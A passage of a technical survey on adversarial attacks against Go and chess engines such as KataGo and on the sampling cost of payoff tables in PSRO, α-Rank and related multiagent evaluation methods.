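The defences did make attacks harder. None of the new attackers matched the original 97% at 4,096 visits, and in the nine-round process, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. The vision transformer's 467% is high partly because that program had little training. Adapting the existing attacker to the vision transformer took about 73% as much compute as training the vision transformer.

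Nearly all the successful attacks were variants of the ring attack, which amateurs can easily stop. One entirely new attack made the December 2023 version give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

From May 2023 to May 2024, the attackers' win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 75%, although KataGo was receiving more training against the attack. The rise does not show that KataGo became more exploitable, because each figure comes from a different attacker and is only a lower bound. A better attacker might have won more than 47% of games against the May 2023 version.

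Testing a defence against an existing attacker estimates the program's value against only one fixed opponent, so it does not measure exploitability. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests ResTNet, a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers, in this way. Tseng and colleagues describe the network as more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

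### When the search finds no exploit

A successful attack shows that a policy is exploitable, however the researchers found it. A failed attack is much harder to interpret because the attacker may have learned badly. For example, one attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round process at 512 visits, but it stopped improving at 4,096 visits, where it won only 4%. If this had been the only test, the program would have looked nearly safe with that much search. Another attacker, with about five times as much training compute, won 59% at 4,096 visits.

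Three of the intermediate versions also appeared robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly. The final attacker later beat every version, even with a large amount of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three versions were no more robust than the last one and that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against a program they had built with AlphaZero's method. They found an exploit for an early version but not for later ones, though even the later program was not especially strong and could not beat the standard chess engine Stockfish above level 5. They think the attacker never won a game and so had no successes to learn from. It had started from random play against the program, without the gradual increase in difficulty that Wang and colleagues used for Go.

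A failed attack is still evidence of how hard a policy is to exploit, because it shows that a given algorithm, with a given budget and level of access to the policy, did not find an exploit. The failure is more informative if the same procedure finds known weaknesses in similar policies, and if several attackers fail from different starting points. Ordinary use that reveals no exploit is weaker evidence. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses their attacks found.

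No number of failed attacks gives an upper bound on exploitability. That requires a calculation or proof that covers every possible opponent.

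## The cost of a payoff table for a pool of policies

Training an attacker against a frozen policy reveals a weakness but does not repair it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) trains policies by adding each such attacker to a pool, finding a good mixture of the policies in the pool, and training the next attacker against that mixture. To find the mixture, PSRO needs a payoff table of how the policies in the pool do against one another. A model-free learner can fill in this table only by playing games, and this sometimes takes more games than the training does.

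### How PSRO works

The method comes from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). It has six steps:

1. Give each player a pool containing one policy, usually one that moves at random.
2. Play the policies against one another and record their average returns in the payoff table.
3. Solve the table by choosing a probability for each policy in each pool, usually at a Nash equilibrium of the table.
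4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents who draw one of their policies from this mixture at the start of every game.
5. Add the new policies to the pools and play the combinations that are missing from the table.
6. Return to step 3, and stop when no new policy gains anything or the budget runs out.

In rock-paper-scissors, both players can share one pool. Suppose it starts with "always rock". The best response is "always paper", and the equilibrium of the two-policy table is to play paper every time. The best response to that is "always scissors". The table now contains the whole game, and the equilibrium is to play each policy a third of the time. No new policy can gain against this mixture, so PSRO stops.

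Step 3 can use other rules. Weighting all the policies equally gives fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response. When step 3 uses a Nash equilibrium, PSRO is the double oracle algorithm with sampled payoffs and learned best responses in place of exact ones.

The opponents do not learn during step 4, so training each new policy is a single-player problem. Smith, Anthony and Wellman point out in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) that the mixture still makes learning harder, because the learner cannot see which policy its opponent has drawn.

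Solving the table takes computation but no games. The method uses games to train best responses and fill in the table. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) identify these as its two resource-intensive parts in their survey of the field, *Policy Space Response Oracles*.

### Counting the entries

In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game where both players share a pool of $M$ policies, there are $M^2$ ordered pairs. A policy averages 0 against itself, and policy A's average result against policy B is the negative of B's against A. That leaves $M(M-1)/2$ pairs to play, and the $M$th policy adds $M-1$ of them.

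If the players have different roles, each needs a separate pool. With $N$ players and $M$ policies each, the table has $M^N$ entries. Before the latest expansion it had $(M-1)^N$, so the number of new entries is

$$M^N-(M-1)^N.$$

For large pools this is roughly $N M^{N-1}$.

| Players | Entries, $M = 10$ | New in last expansion | Entries, $M = 50$ | New in last expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 19 | 2,500 | 99 |
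| 3 | 1,000 | 271 | 125,000 | 7,351 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 3,439 | 6,250,000 | 485,199 |

The number of entries in the payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players $N$, but not with the pool size $M$. Doubling the pools in a three-player game multiplies the number of entries by eight, while each additional player multiplies it by $M$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that both $M$ and $N$ can cause an exponential explosion, which is incorrect for $M$.

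The three-player figures are realistic. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, ran PSRO on three-player Leduc hold'em until each pool had 50 policies. They averaged 1,000 games per entry, so a complete table would have taken 125 million games. Smith and his co-authors accepted less accurate entries, typically playing 30 games for each but only three in a three-player game, because of the number of combinations. If each side wins half the time, the standard error of the estimated win rate is 9 percentage points with 30 games and 29 with three.

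### How large the pool can grow

Liu and colleagues note that existing methods often run for more than 100 iterations even in Leduc hold'em. In the worst case, the pool has to include every deterministic policy. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an enlarged rock-paper-scissors in which each move beats one neighbour, loses to the other and ties with the rest. If the number of moves is odd, the only equilibrium is to play all of them equally often, so a pool of single moves must contain every one. The paper's version has six moves and doesn't need them all, because playing three alternate moves a third of the time each is also an equilibrium.

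Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove a more general result. For any rule that chooses the mixture from the table alone, and any number of policies, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with that many policies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all of them. In some of these games, a rule that also used payoffs from outside the pool would finish within $S+2$ iterations, where $S$ is the number of policies in the equilibrium mixture. Zhang and colleagues built each game to defeat a particular rule, so the theorem does not predict typical pool sizes, but it does mean that no rule that uses only the table can guarantee a small pool in every game.

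### One hundred policies

A symmetric game with a pool of 100 policies has 4,950 pairs. McAleer and colleagues played 3,000 games per matchup in their experiments with neural networks. At that rate, the full table would take about 14.9 million games. For two evenly matched policies, 3,000 games give a 95% margin of error of 1.8 percentage points on the win rate. About 250 of the 4,950 true win rates would still fall outside their 95% margins.

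Suppose the experimenter wants every win rate in the table to be within 0.01 of the truth, with 95% confidence for the table as a whole. The *union bound* states that the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities. It is therefore enough to allow each pair a failure probability of $0.05/4{,}950$, or about one in 99,000. Hoeffding's inequality then requires

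$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2 \times 4{,}950/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 61{,}000$$

games per pair, or about 300 million in all.

By the same inequality, a single matchup takes about 18,400 games, so joint confidence multiplies the games needed per pair by only 3.3. The number needed per pair grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs, and the total is that number multiplied by the number of pairs. The normal approximation would reduce the requirement to about 49,000 games per pair, which is still 241 million in total. By Hoeffding's inequality, 3,000 games per pair guarantee only that all the estimated win rates are within 0.045 of their true values.

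The union bound holds even when the estimates are dependent. It also holds when earlier entries influence which policies PSRO trains later, provided that the experimenter estimates each new entry from fresh games and fixes the final pool size in advance.

### When the table takes more games than the training

Liu and colleagues give an example with four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per entry. The last expansion adds 3,439 entries, which take 3.439 million games. They compare this with roughly 10,000 games to train a best response, but PSRO trains one for each of the four players in the same iteration, so the comparison should be with roughly 40,000 games. The new entries then take about 86 times as many games as the training, rather than 344 times.

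The figure of 10,000 may also be too low. The paper's lists of settings give 20,000 games per best response for Leduc hold'em and 30,000 for Goofspiel, while the caption to its main results gives 200,000 and 300,000. The choice makes a large difference. If an entry takes $K$ games and a best response takes $B$, the table needs more games than the training in any iteration where

$$M^N-(M-1)^N > \frac{NB}{K}.$$

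The next table shows when this first happens with $K = 1{,}000$.

| Players | $B = 10{,}000$ | $B = 300{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11th policy | 301st policy |
| 3 | 4th policy | 18th policy |
| 4 | 3rd policy | 8th policy |

With three or more players, filling in the table soon takes most of the games played, under either assumption. With two players, training can still take most of them for hundreds of iterations if best responses are hard to learn.

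Running time is a different measure from sample count, because training also involves updating a neural network. Liu and colleagues timed the parts of PSRO and concluded that filling in and solving the payoff table took significantly longer than training the best responses, by a margin that grew with the number of players and iterations. Because they timed filling in and solving the table together, their result does not isolate the time spent playing the games.

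The reported total running times allow a rough check of the claim that the table is the main cost. The new method plays no separate games to fill a table. Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as this method in Leduc hold'em, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. If the rest of the work took equally long in both methods, the table accounted for 61%, 45% and 84% of PSRO's running time. The 45% fits poorly with the claim, although any extra work in the new method would make the true share higher. These percentages are only approximate, because the two methods also train their best responses differently. The evidence is strongest for three-player Goofspiel, where the ratio is largest.

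### Games that papers do not count

Many papers on PSRO leave the games played to fill the payoff table out of their measures of sample efficiency. McAleer and colleagues say that they don't count these games when they compare other methods with PSRO. This favours standard PSRO, because their own method needs no table, and counting the games would have strengthened their conclusion. For their smallest games, they calculated the payoffs exactly instead of estimating them from play. Smith and his co-authors aimed to reduce the number of training steps, and they measure efficiency in those steps.

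Leaving the payoff table's games out of the sample count can make a saving look larger than it is. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) train all the players' best responses on one shared set of games. In two-player Leduc hold'em, standard PSRO used 10,000 training games per player in each of 100 iterations, or 2 million in total. The best version of their method reached nearly the same exploitability with half as many training games.

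After 100 iterations, each player has about 101 policies, so the table has about 10,200 entries. At 1,000 games per entry, filling it would take another 10.2 million games. With these games included, the method would reduce the total from 12.2 million to 11.2 million, a saving of 8% instead of 50%. In a game as small as Leduc hold'em, an experimenter can avoid this sampling by calculating the payoffs exactly, but not in the large games PSRO is intended for.

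Wang and Wellman report how many table entries they evaluated and how many games each one took, so readers can calculate the total number of games.

### From errors in the table to errors in the equilibrium

Let $A_{ij}$ be player 1's true average return when its policy $i$ meets player 2's policy $j$, let $\hat A_{ij}$ be the estimate, and let $\tau$ be the largest error in the table. Suppose the mixtures $x$ and $y$ form an equilibrium of the estimated table. If player 1 switches from $x$ to policy $i$, its true average return is

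$$(Ay)_i \;\le\; (\hat A y)_i+\tau \;\le\; x^{\top}\!\hat A y+\tau \;\le\; x^{\top}\!A y+2\tau.$$

The first and last inequalities hold because an average of entries cannot be wrong by more than the largest error in those entries. The middle one holds because no policy gains against $y$ in the estimated table. Player 1 can therefore gain at most $2\tau$ by deviating in the true game. The same argument works for every player, however many there are, so an equilibrium of the estimated table is a $2\tau$-equilibrium of the true one.

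The result is slightly stronger in a two-player zero-sum game. Adding the two players' gains cancels $x^{\top}\!Ay$, so the sum is at most $2\tau$. In the 100-policy example, with 61,000 games per pair, the combined gain is at most two percentage points of win rate, with 95% confidence. With 3,000 games per pair, the limit is nine points.

A small gain does not mean that the mixture itself is close to the right one. Suppose two policies, A and B, are almost evenly matched:

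| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.01 |
| B | −0.01 | 0 |

If policy A has an expected payoff of 0.01 against policy B in a symmetric zero-sum game, the only equilibrium is for both players to use A. If the estimate of that payoff is even slightly negative, the only equilibrium of the estimated table is for both to use B. When each game ends in +1 or −1, an average over 3,000 games has a standard error of 0.018, so the estimate is negative about 29% of the time. Getting the sign right with 97.5% probability takes about 38,400 games.

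The jump occurs because the policies are nearly tied. In rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium mixes all three moves, raising paper's payoff against rock from 1 to 1.02 increases the share of scissors only from 33.3% to 33.8%.

Within the pool, choosing B instead of A lowers the value by only 0.01. But the $2\tau$ bound covers only switches to policies in the pool, and two policies that tie there can perform very differently against other opponents. In matching pennies, suppose player 1's pool contains "toss a fair coin" and "always heads", while player 2's contains only "toss a fair coin". Both of player 1's policies have a true value of 0, so which one looks better depends on noise, even though only "always heads" is exploitable. PSRO can detect this difference only by training a new policy for player 2.

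### Rankings and the order of payoffs

Researchers also use payoff tables to rank policies. A single rating for each policy, such as the Elo rating used in chess, cannot represent intransitive results like those in rock-paper-scissors, and Nash equilibria are hard to compute outside two-player zero-sum games. *α-Rank* avoids both problems by simulating a simple process of change:

1. Start with any combination of policies, one for each player.
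2. Pick a player and one of that player's other policies at random.
3. Make the switch if it raises that player's payoff, and leave the policy unchanged if it lowers it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 indefinitely, and score each combination by the share of time the process spends there.

This is the limit of infinite α. With a finite α, the process sometimes makes harmful switches. In matching pennies with "always heads" and "always tails" in each pool, one player always gains by switching, so the process cycles through the four combinations and each combination gets a score of 1/4.

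Step 3 uses only the order of the payoffs. A policy that is better by 0.01 has the same effect as one that is better by 1, so errors that preserve the order do not matter. A single reversed comparison can change the whole ranking. In the table for A and B, the process ends with both players using A, but if the sign of the estimate is wrong, it ends with both using B.

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculate how many games are enough to get every comparison right. Suppose payoffs lie between $-R$ and $R$, and any two of a player's policies differ by at least $\Delta$ against the same opponents. Every comparison is correct if each estimate is within $\Delta/2$ of the truth. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all the players' payoffs then give

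$$n > \frac{8R^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2N|S|}{\delta}$$

games per entry, where $|S|$ is the number of entries and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For two players with ten policies each, payoffs between −1 and 1, a gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is $800 \times \ln 8{,}000$, or about 7,200 games per entry and 720,000 in all. With four players and the same gap, it is about 11,400 games per entry. The total rises to 114 million because there are 100 times as many entries.

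Larger pools also make the gap smaller. If $M$ payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the two closest are at most $2/(M-1)$ apart. With 100 policies for each of two players, the gap is at most about 0.02, and the bound requires at least 266,000 games per entry, or 2.7 billion in total. If two policies tie exactly, as all of player 1's policies do against a fair coin in matching pennies, the gap is zero and no number of games is enough.

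A finite α would remove the strict dependence on order, but the bound that Rowland and colleagues prove for that case is far too large to use. For a table of 100 entries, it contains a factor of more than $10^{400}$.

Both results are upper bounds on the number of games needed. The bound for infinite α is also wasteful, because it uses the smallest gap in the table to set the number of games for every entry, although most comparisons may need far fewer. Rowland and colleagues note that experimenters rarely know the gaps in advance, so they also developed methods that decide during sampling which entries need more games.

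## Reducing the number of games a payoff table needs

Sampling every entry of a payoff table equally often wastes games, because a few dozen can show that one policy usually beats another, and many entries have no effect on the equilibrium. An experimenter can save games by stopping early on entries where the result is already clear, concentrating on entries that could change the equilibrium, predicting some entries from others, or doing without the table. Each of these methods depends on an assumption about the game.

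### Stopping when a comparison is clear

Rowland and colleagues designed the algorithm ResponseGraphUCB for experimenters who do not know the payoff gaps in advance. Because α-Rank uses only the order of the payoffs, the algorithm only has to compare each player's policies against the same opponents:

1. List every comparison.
2. Play a game for an entry that appears in an unresolved comparison, and update that entry's average and confidence interval.
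3. Remove a comparison from the list once its two confidence intervals no longer overlap.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

The number of games needed to settle a comparison grows as the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.1 takes about 25 times as many games as a gap of 0.5. The final ranking is correct with a probability that the experimenter chose beforehand.

The saving in games disappears when payoffs are close. If two payoffs are exactly equal, their confidence intervals should keep overlapping however many games are played, so Rowland and colleagues exclude exact ties. Leaving the closest comparisons unresolved could change the whole α-Rank result, but it loses little within the pool when solving for a Nash equilibrium.

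*Progressive sampling* methods apply early stopping to equilibria. They sample the table in rounds and stop sampling an entry once its confidence interval shows that it cannot affect the result. The guarantee covers every remaining entry, so it requires many games. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, note that one published schedule starts with 294 games per entry. With 14 policies on each side, that is about 57,600 games before the method can stop sampling any entry.

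### How much large gaps can save

Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, calculate the possible saving for zero-sum tables with two policies per player. Suppose the rows are $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, and the only equilibrium mixes both policies on each side. Let $g$ be the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column, and let $D = a-b-c+d$. Finding a pair of mixtures whose payoff is within ε of the game's value takes about

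$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\; \max\left(\frac{1}{g^2},\,\frac{1}{\varepsilon|D|}\right)\right\}$$

games, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Matching pennies has $g = 2$ and $|D| = 4$, so at ε = 0.01 this is 25 games instead of 10,000.

The saving is so large because the two players' errors multiply. If both players are 0.1 away from a fair coin on the scale $x = 2p-1$, the payoff between them is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ from the true value, but a best responder could still win 0.1 per game from either of them. Maiti and colleagues prove that the number of games needed to find an ε-equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε, still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Large gaps reduce only the constant factor. PSRO needs mixtures that are hard to exploit, so it gets this smaller benefit.

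Gaps help more when each player has a single best policy at equilibrium. The experimenter then only has to compare the equilibrium entry with the others in its row and column. According to *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025), the smallest possible number of games is about the sum of $1/\text{gap}^2$ over these comparisons, and an algorithm called Midsearch achieves it. With 100 policies per player and gaps of 0.1, the sum is 19,800. Sampling all 10,000 entries to the same precision would take a million games.

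Larger tables with mixed equilibria are harder to analyse. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem*, give a sample bound for tables of any size that grows as $1/\varepsilon$. Their algorithm first finds which policies belong in the mixture, by checking whether the game's value changes when it leaves one out, and then estimates their probabilities. The faster rate applies to a weaker goal, because the estimated mixture has to be close to an equilibrium only on average over runs, and any single run can be further away. The bound is also proportional to the number of entries in the table, so the method reduces the samples needed for high precision but not the number of entries to estimate.

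A player whose games count while it is still learning can also benefit from large gaps. If it plays the equilibrium of its current estimated table, its mixture is off by about $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ games. An opponent who always best-responds gains about that much each game, or roughly $\sqrt T$ over $T$ games. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) proves that this approach can do no better, even in two-by-two games with large gaps. The paper's algorithms keep the loss to a power of $\log T$ by using the opponent's observed actions. When the player sees only one entry per game, the paper's result covers just two-by-two tables. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) addresses larger ones. This loss doesn't matter in PSRO, because PSRO fills its table with practice games.

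### Choosing games that could change the ranking

ResponseGraphUCB settles every comparison, including those that make no difference to the result. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, illustrate this with two good agents and two bad ones. The good agents win every game against the bad ones, and the second good agent beats the first 55% of the time. α-Rank therefore gives the second good agent all the weight. The two bad agents each win half their games against each other, and settling which is better would not change the ranking.

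In tests, ResponseGraphUCB divided its games between the good pair and the bad pair. By the normal approximation, about 380 games are enough to show with 97.5% probability which good agent is better. No number of games can separate the bad agents, so the algorithm would normally never stop.

Rashid and colleagues choose games by their expected effect on the ranking:

1. Keep a probability distribution over possible payoff tables, given the results so far.
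2. For each entry, imagine several possible results of playing it, and update the distribution for each one.
3. Draw tables from each updated distribution, compute their α-Rank results, and measure how much the results still vary.
4. Play the entry that is expected to leave the least uncertainty about the ranking.

This method concentrated on the good pair. Overall, it improved on ResponseGraphUCB slightly with four agents and clearly with eight, three of which were good. The advantage grew when both methods also used the information that some entries had to be equal. Prior information of this kind can give misleading results if it is wrong.

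The method needs fewer games but more computation. With four agents, choosing one entry takes 80,000 calculations of α-Rank, which is worthwhile only if games are slow. Rashid and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the ranking vanishes if the method plans a whole sequence of games in advance. Because this takes too much computation, they plan one choice at a time, which the proof does not cover.

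### Errors that cannot affect the equilibrium

Lanier and colleagues introduced *regret-weighted payoff sampling* (RWPS), which chooses which payoff entries to sample for finding Nash equilibria and predicts the rest. If the largest error in a payoff table is $\tau$, a player can gain at most $2\tau$ by deviating from an equilibrium of that table. This standard bound is not very informative for RWPS, because the method deliberately leaves unimportant entries inaccurate, which makes $\tau$ large.

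Lanier and colleagues replace the largest error with a weighted one. Let $x$ and $y$ be an equilibrium of the estimated table $\hat A$, and let

$$e_i = \sum_j y_j\,|\hat A_{ij}-A_{ij}|$$

be the average error in row $i$, weighted by how often the opponent plays each policy. If player 1 switches from $x$ to policy $i$, its true average return is

$$(Ay)_i \;\le\; (\hat Ay)_i + e_i \;\le\; x^{\top}\!\hat Ay + e_i \;\le\; x^{\top}\!Ay + \sum_k x_k e_k + e_i.$$

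Player 1 can therefore gain at most $2\max_i e_i$. The same argument works for player 2, and the game need not be zero-sum. Suppose the opponent mixes two policies whose columns have errors of 0.02, while the other columns have errors of 0.5. The standard bound on the gain is then 1, and the weighted bound is 0.04.

The weighted bound also shows which entries an experimenter has to measure. Suppose a defender has $n_D$ policies and mixes $s_D$ of them, while an attacker has $n_A$ and mixes $s_A$. To check that the defender cannot gain by switching, the experimenter needs every defender policy against each attacker policy in the mixture, which is $n_D s_A$ entries. Checking the attacker takes $n_A s_D$. These two sets share $s_D s_A$ entries, so the total is

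$$n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A.$$

The saving depends on how many policies the equilibrium uses. With 21 policies per side, the payoff table has 441 entries. If each side mixes two policies, the experimenter needs $42 + 42 - 4 = 80$ of them, or 18%. If each side mixes twelve, the experimenter needs $252 + 252 - 144 = 360$, or 82%.

Once the experimenter has measured these entries, errors in the others cannot make the mixture more exploitable within the pool. The mixture is unknown at first, but the experimenter can solve the partly predicted table, measure the missing entries for the resulting mixture, and solve again. Lanier and colleagues prove that this process stops after at most $n_D+n_A$ rounds and never requires measuring more entries than the full table contains.

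### How RWPS works

RWPS itself usually works with a fixed budget that may be too small to cover all these entries. In each PSRO iteration it does the following:

1. Describe each policy with a list of numbers, such as its average actions in a fixed set of test states. This takes no games.
2. Train three small neural networks on every entry measured so far, and use them to predict the unmeasured entries. The disagreement between their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty.
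3. Solve 32 randomly varied versions of the table, and average the resulting mixtures. Blend each average with a uniform mixture so that every policy keeps some weight.
4. Score each unmeasured entry by multiplying its two policies' weights by the uncertainty of the prediction.
5. Measure the entry with the highest score, or, 15% of the time, a random entry.
6. Retrain the networks after each batch of measurements. When the budget runs out, solve the table using measured values where they exist and predictions elsewhere.

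Because the networks train on all earlier measurements, a game played in one iteration continues to be useful in later ones.

### Twelve rounds of PSRO

Lanier and colleagues compared RWPS with other methods over twelve PSRO iterations, in which each side's pool grew from three policies to fourteen. They ran each test with 16 random seeds. In the first game, each policy has a hidden quality, and payoffs depend on the qualities of both sides' policies. In the second, Colonel Blotto, each side divides five soldiers among three battlefields, which gives 21 possible policies.

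The table shows final exploitability, here the larger of the two players' possible gains, as a fraction of the payoff range. Minimum-regret-first search, an older method, checks the most promising combinations of policies for profitable deviations.

| Method | Episodes for the table | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Full table | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |
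| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random entries, no learned predictions | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Progressive sampling | 256 | 0.223 | 0.627 |

In the hidden-quality game, RWPS used a third as many episodes as the full table and ended with lower exploitability, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). In Colonel Blotto, the full table was significantly better (p = 0.004).

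The formula for the number of necessary entries may explain why. Each measurement took four episodes, so RWPS made 64 measurements, while the full table had 196 entries. If the equilibria in the final pools mixed two policies per side in the first game and twelve in the second, the necessary entries would number 52 and 192, and 64 measurements would be enough only for the first game.

Progressive sampling did badly because its budget was too small for it to start. In the last iteration, the budget covered about ten measurements, far short of the 294 games per entry in the published schedule. In a separate test on fixed 21-by-21 tables, two of the three progressive methods matched RWPS once they had 100 times the budget of a full table. Even then, the one designed for mixed equilibria had stopped sampling only 0.5% of payoffs in the hidden-quality game and 6.1% in Colonel Blotto. That test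 used only four seeds and an earlier version of RWPS, but it suggests that progressive sampling suits experimenters who need a guarantee for the whole table and can run enough games to get one.

RWPS also had the lowest exploitability at the smallest budgets in two cybersecurity simulators, CyGym and a new game in which an attacker hijacks language-model agents. These tests were small, since the methods began with 25 of 36 entries already measured in CyGym and 36 of 49 in the new game. RWPS reached its best level after measuring one more entry. In a third simulator, payoff differences were smaller than the noise, and RWPS had no advantage.

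### What a guarantee costs

The weighted bounds were four to six times tighter than the $2\tau$ bound in tests on fixed tables. Their formulas contain the difference between the estimated and true tables, so an experimenter can compute only a looser certificate, which assumes the highest possible payoff for every unmeasured entry. Lanier and colleagues nevertheless write in their conclusion that the weighted bounds need no access to the true payoffs.

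With four episodes per entry, this certificate guaranteed only that exploitability in the hidden-quality game was below about 0.94 on average, while the true figure was 0.017. Certifying a bound of 0.10 with the 80 necessary entries takes 101 episodes per entry, or 8,080 in total, and certifying 0.05 takes 408 per entry, or 32,640 in total. Measuring the full table at the same precision would take about 44,500 and 180,000 episodes, respectively. Measuring only the necessary entries reduces the total number of episodes by 82%, but does not change the number required per entry.

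### Predicting entries without playing them

Learned predictions accounted for 62% of RWPS's improvement in both the hidden-quality game and Colonel Blotto, and choosing entries by score accounted for the other 38%. In the hidden-quality game, choosing entries at random and filling the gaps with a flat value gave an exploitability of 0.113. Learned predictions reduced this to 0.058, and choosing entries by score reduced it further to 0.024. In Colonel Blotto, the figures were 0.293, 0.162 and 0.082.

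Prediction works well when a table has a simple structure. The hidden-quality payoffs have *rank one*, meaning each entry is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column, so a 21-by-21 table depends on about 41 numbers instead of 441. A model with the right structure can also average out noise across the table. On a fixed pool, measuring only the 80 necessary entries and predicting the rest gave an exploitability of 0.017, compared with 0.033 for measuring all 441. The full table was noisy because it used only four episodes per entry, and fitting a rank-one table to those measurements halved its exploitability.

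Intransitive games do not have this structure. In rock-paper-scissors, every move scores zero against itself, so in a rank-one table each move's row number or column number would have to be zero. That would make every entry in the move's row or column zero, but each move beats one of the others and loses to the other. Colonel Blotto's table has an effective rank above four. Measuring 360 of its entries and predicting the other 81 gave an exploitability of 0.062, compared with 0.043 for the full table.

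More flexible models can make worse predictions when data are scarce. In the game with language-model agents, the neural networks predicted unmeasured entries less accurately than a plain average did, so Lanier and colleagues used a rank-one model instead. Another option is to learn a model of the game itself and play the missing matchups inside it. Bighashdel and colleagues mention an earlier method that does this and note that its benefit depends heavily on the model's quality.

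Policies that look alike can also have very different payoffs. Two poker policies might make the same choices in every test state but respond differently to a rare large bet. Lanier and colleagues prove that any deterministic rule that uses only the policies' descriptions and past results can miss a policy that would exploit the current mixture, unless it measures the whole table. RWPS therefore measures some entries at random.

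In the twelve-round experiment, only about 10 of the 64 measurements would have been random. Ten random entries from a 14-by-14 table have about a 48% chance of missing a given attacker policy, so this few random choices give little protection. Measuring all the entries in the formula is safer, because it tests every policy against the opponent's mixture, even if the policies' descriptions look similar.

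### Finding the mixture without a table

PSRO uses the table to choose a mixture of opponents, and some variants find this mixture during training instead. *Anytime PSRO* trains a new policy for one player while adjusting the other player's mixture over its existing pool:

1. Draw an opponent from the current mixture and play a training game against it.
2. Use the game to improve the new policy, and record the result for the opponent that played.
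3. Set each opponent's weight in proportion to $e^{\eta S_i}$, where $S_i$ is that opponent's average result over its last 1,000 games and $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights respond.
4. Repeat until the training budget runs out, then add the new policy to its player's pool.

If two opponents average 0.2 and −0.2 and $\eta = 5$, their weights are 88% and 12%. The process is meant to find the mixture that a best response can exploit least in the full game, whereas an equilibrium of the table is safe only against policies already in the pool. Every game is used both for training and for choosing the mixture.

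Results from training games are out of date because the new policy keeps improving as it trains. If its win rate against an old policy rises steadily from 20% to 80%, the average over training is 50%, but the finished policy wins 80% of the time. Playing more games at every stage of training would not remove this bias. Averaging only recent games helps less as the pool grows, because games against each opponent become less frequent. With 100 policies in equal use, the last 1,000 games against any one of them are spread over 100,000 training games.

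Bandit algorithms can also replace the table by treating each policy in the pool as an action. This is useful in *mean-field games*, which have a very large number of interchangeable players. A policy's payoff in these games can depend in a complicated way on what the whole population does, so a table of pairwise payoffs may not represent it. Mean-field PSRO uses bandit algorithms to find its mixtures of policies.

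In a two-player zero-sum game with $M$ policies per player, bandit algorithms need about $M/\varepsilon^2$ games to find a mixture, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 policies and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is a million games, while measuring all 4,950 pairs in a symmetric game would take about 50 million. But PSRO needs a new mixture whenever the pool grows. A table keeps its old entries, whereas rerunning the bandit algorithms from scratch at every pool size from 1 to 100 would also take about 50 million games. The saving therefore depends on reusing earlier learning or counting games that the training needs anyway.

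### A window of thirty policies

The *Simulation-Free PSRO* method that Liu and colleagues propose also limits the size of the pool. If each new policy trains for 20,000 games, a pool of 100 opponents gets an average of 200 games each, while a pool of 30 gets about 670. Once the pool reaches its limit, the method removes a policy each time it adds one:

1. Record the new policy's average training result against each policy in the pool. These results form a rough payoff table.
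2. Solve the rough table, and put the policies that its equilibrium uses into a first group.
3. Solve the table again for the remaining policies to form the next group, and repeat until every policy has a group.
4. Remove the policy with the smallest weight in the last group.

Removing the policy with the lowest average could be a mistake, because that policy might be the only one that beats the strongest opponent.

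This method ran 1.8 to 6.2 times as fast as standard PSRO. In those tests, which used a window of 30, its exploitability in Leduc hold'em was slightly lower than the best rival's and much lower than the others'. It also had the lowest exploitability in two-player Goofspiel. In the three-player game, computing exploitability required too much computation, so Liu and colleagues used skill ratings instead, and their method was rated highest. They ran each test five times. Removing random policies or leaving the pool unlimited gave worse results in Leduc hold'em.

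The method also used different components in different games. In Leduc hold'em, it rewarded new policies for behaving differently from earlier ones, while in Goofspiel it used the mixture updates from Anytime PSRO. Liu and colleagues report that neither component helped in the other game, so a new game may need its own tuning.

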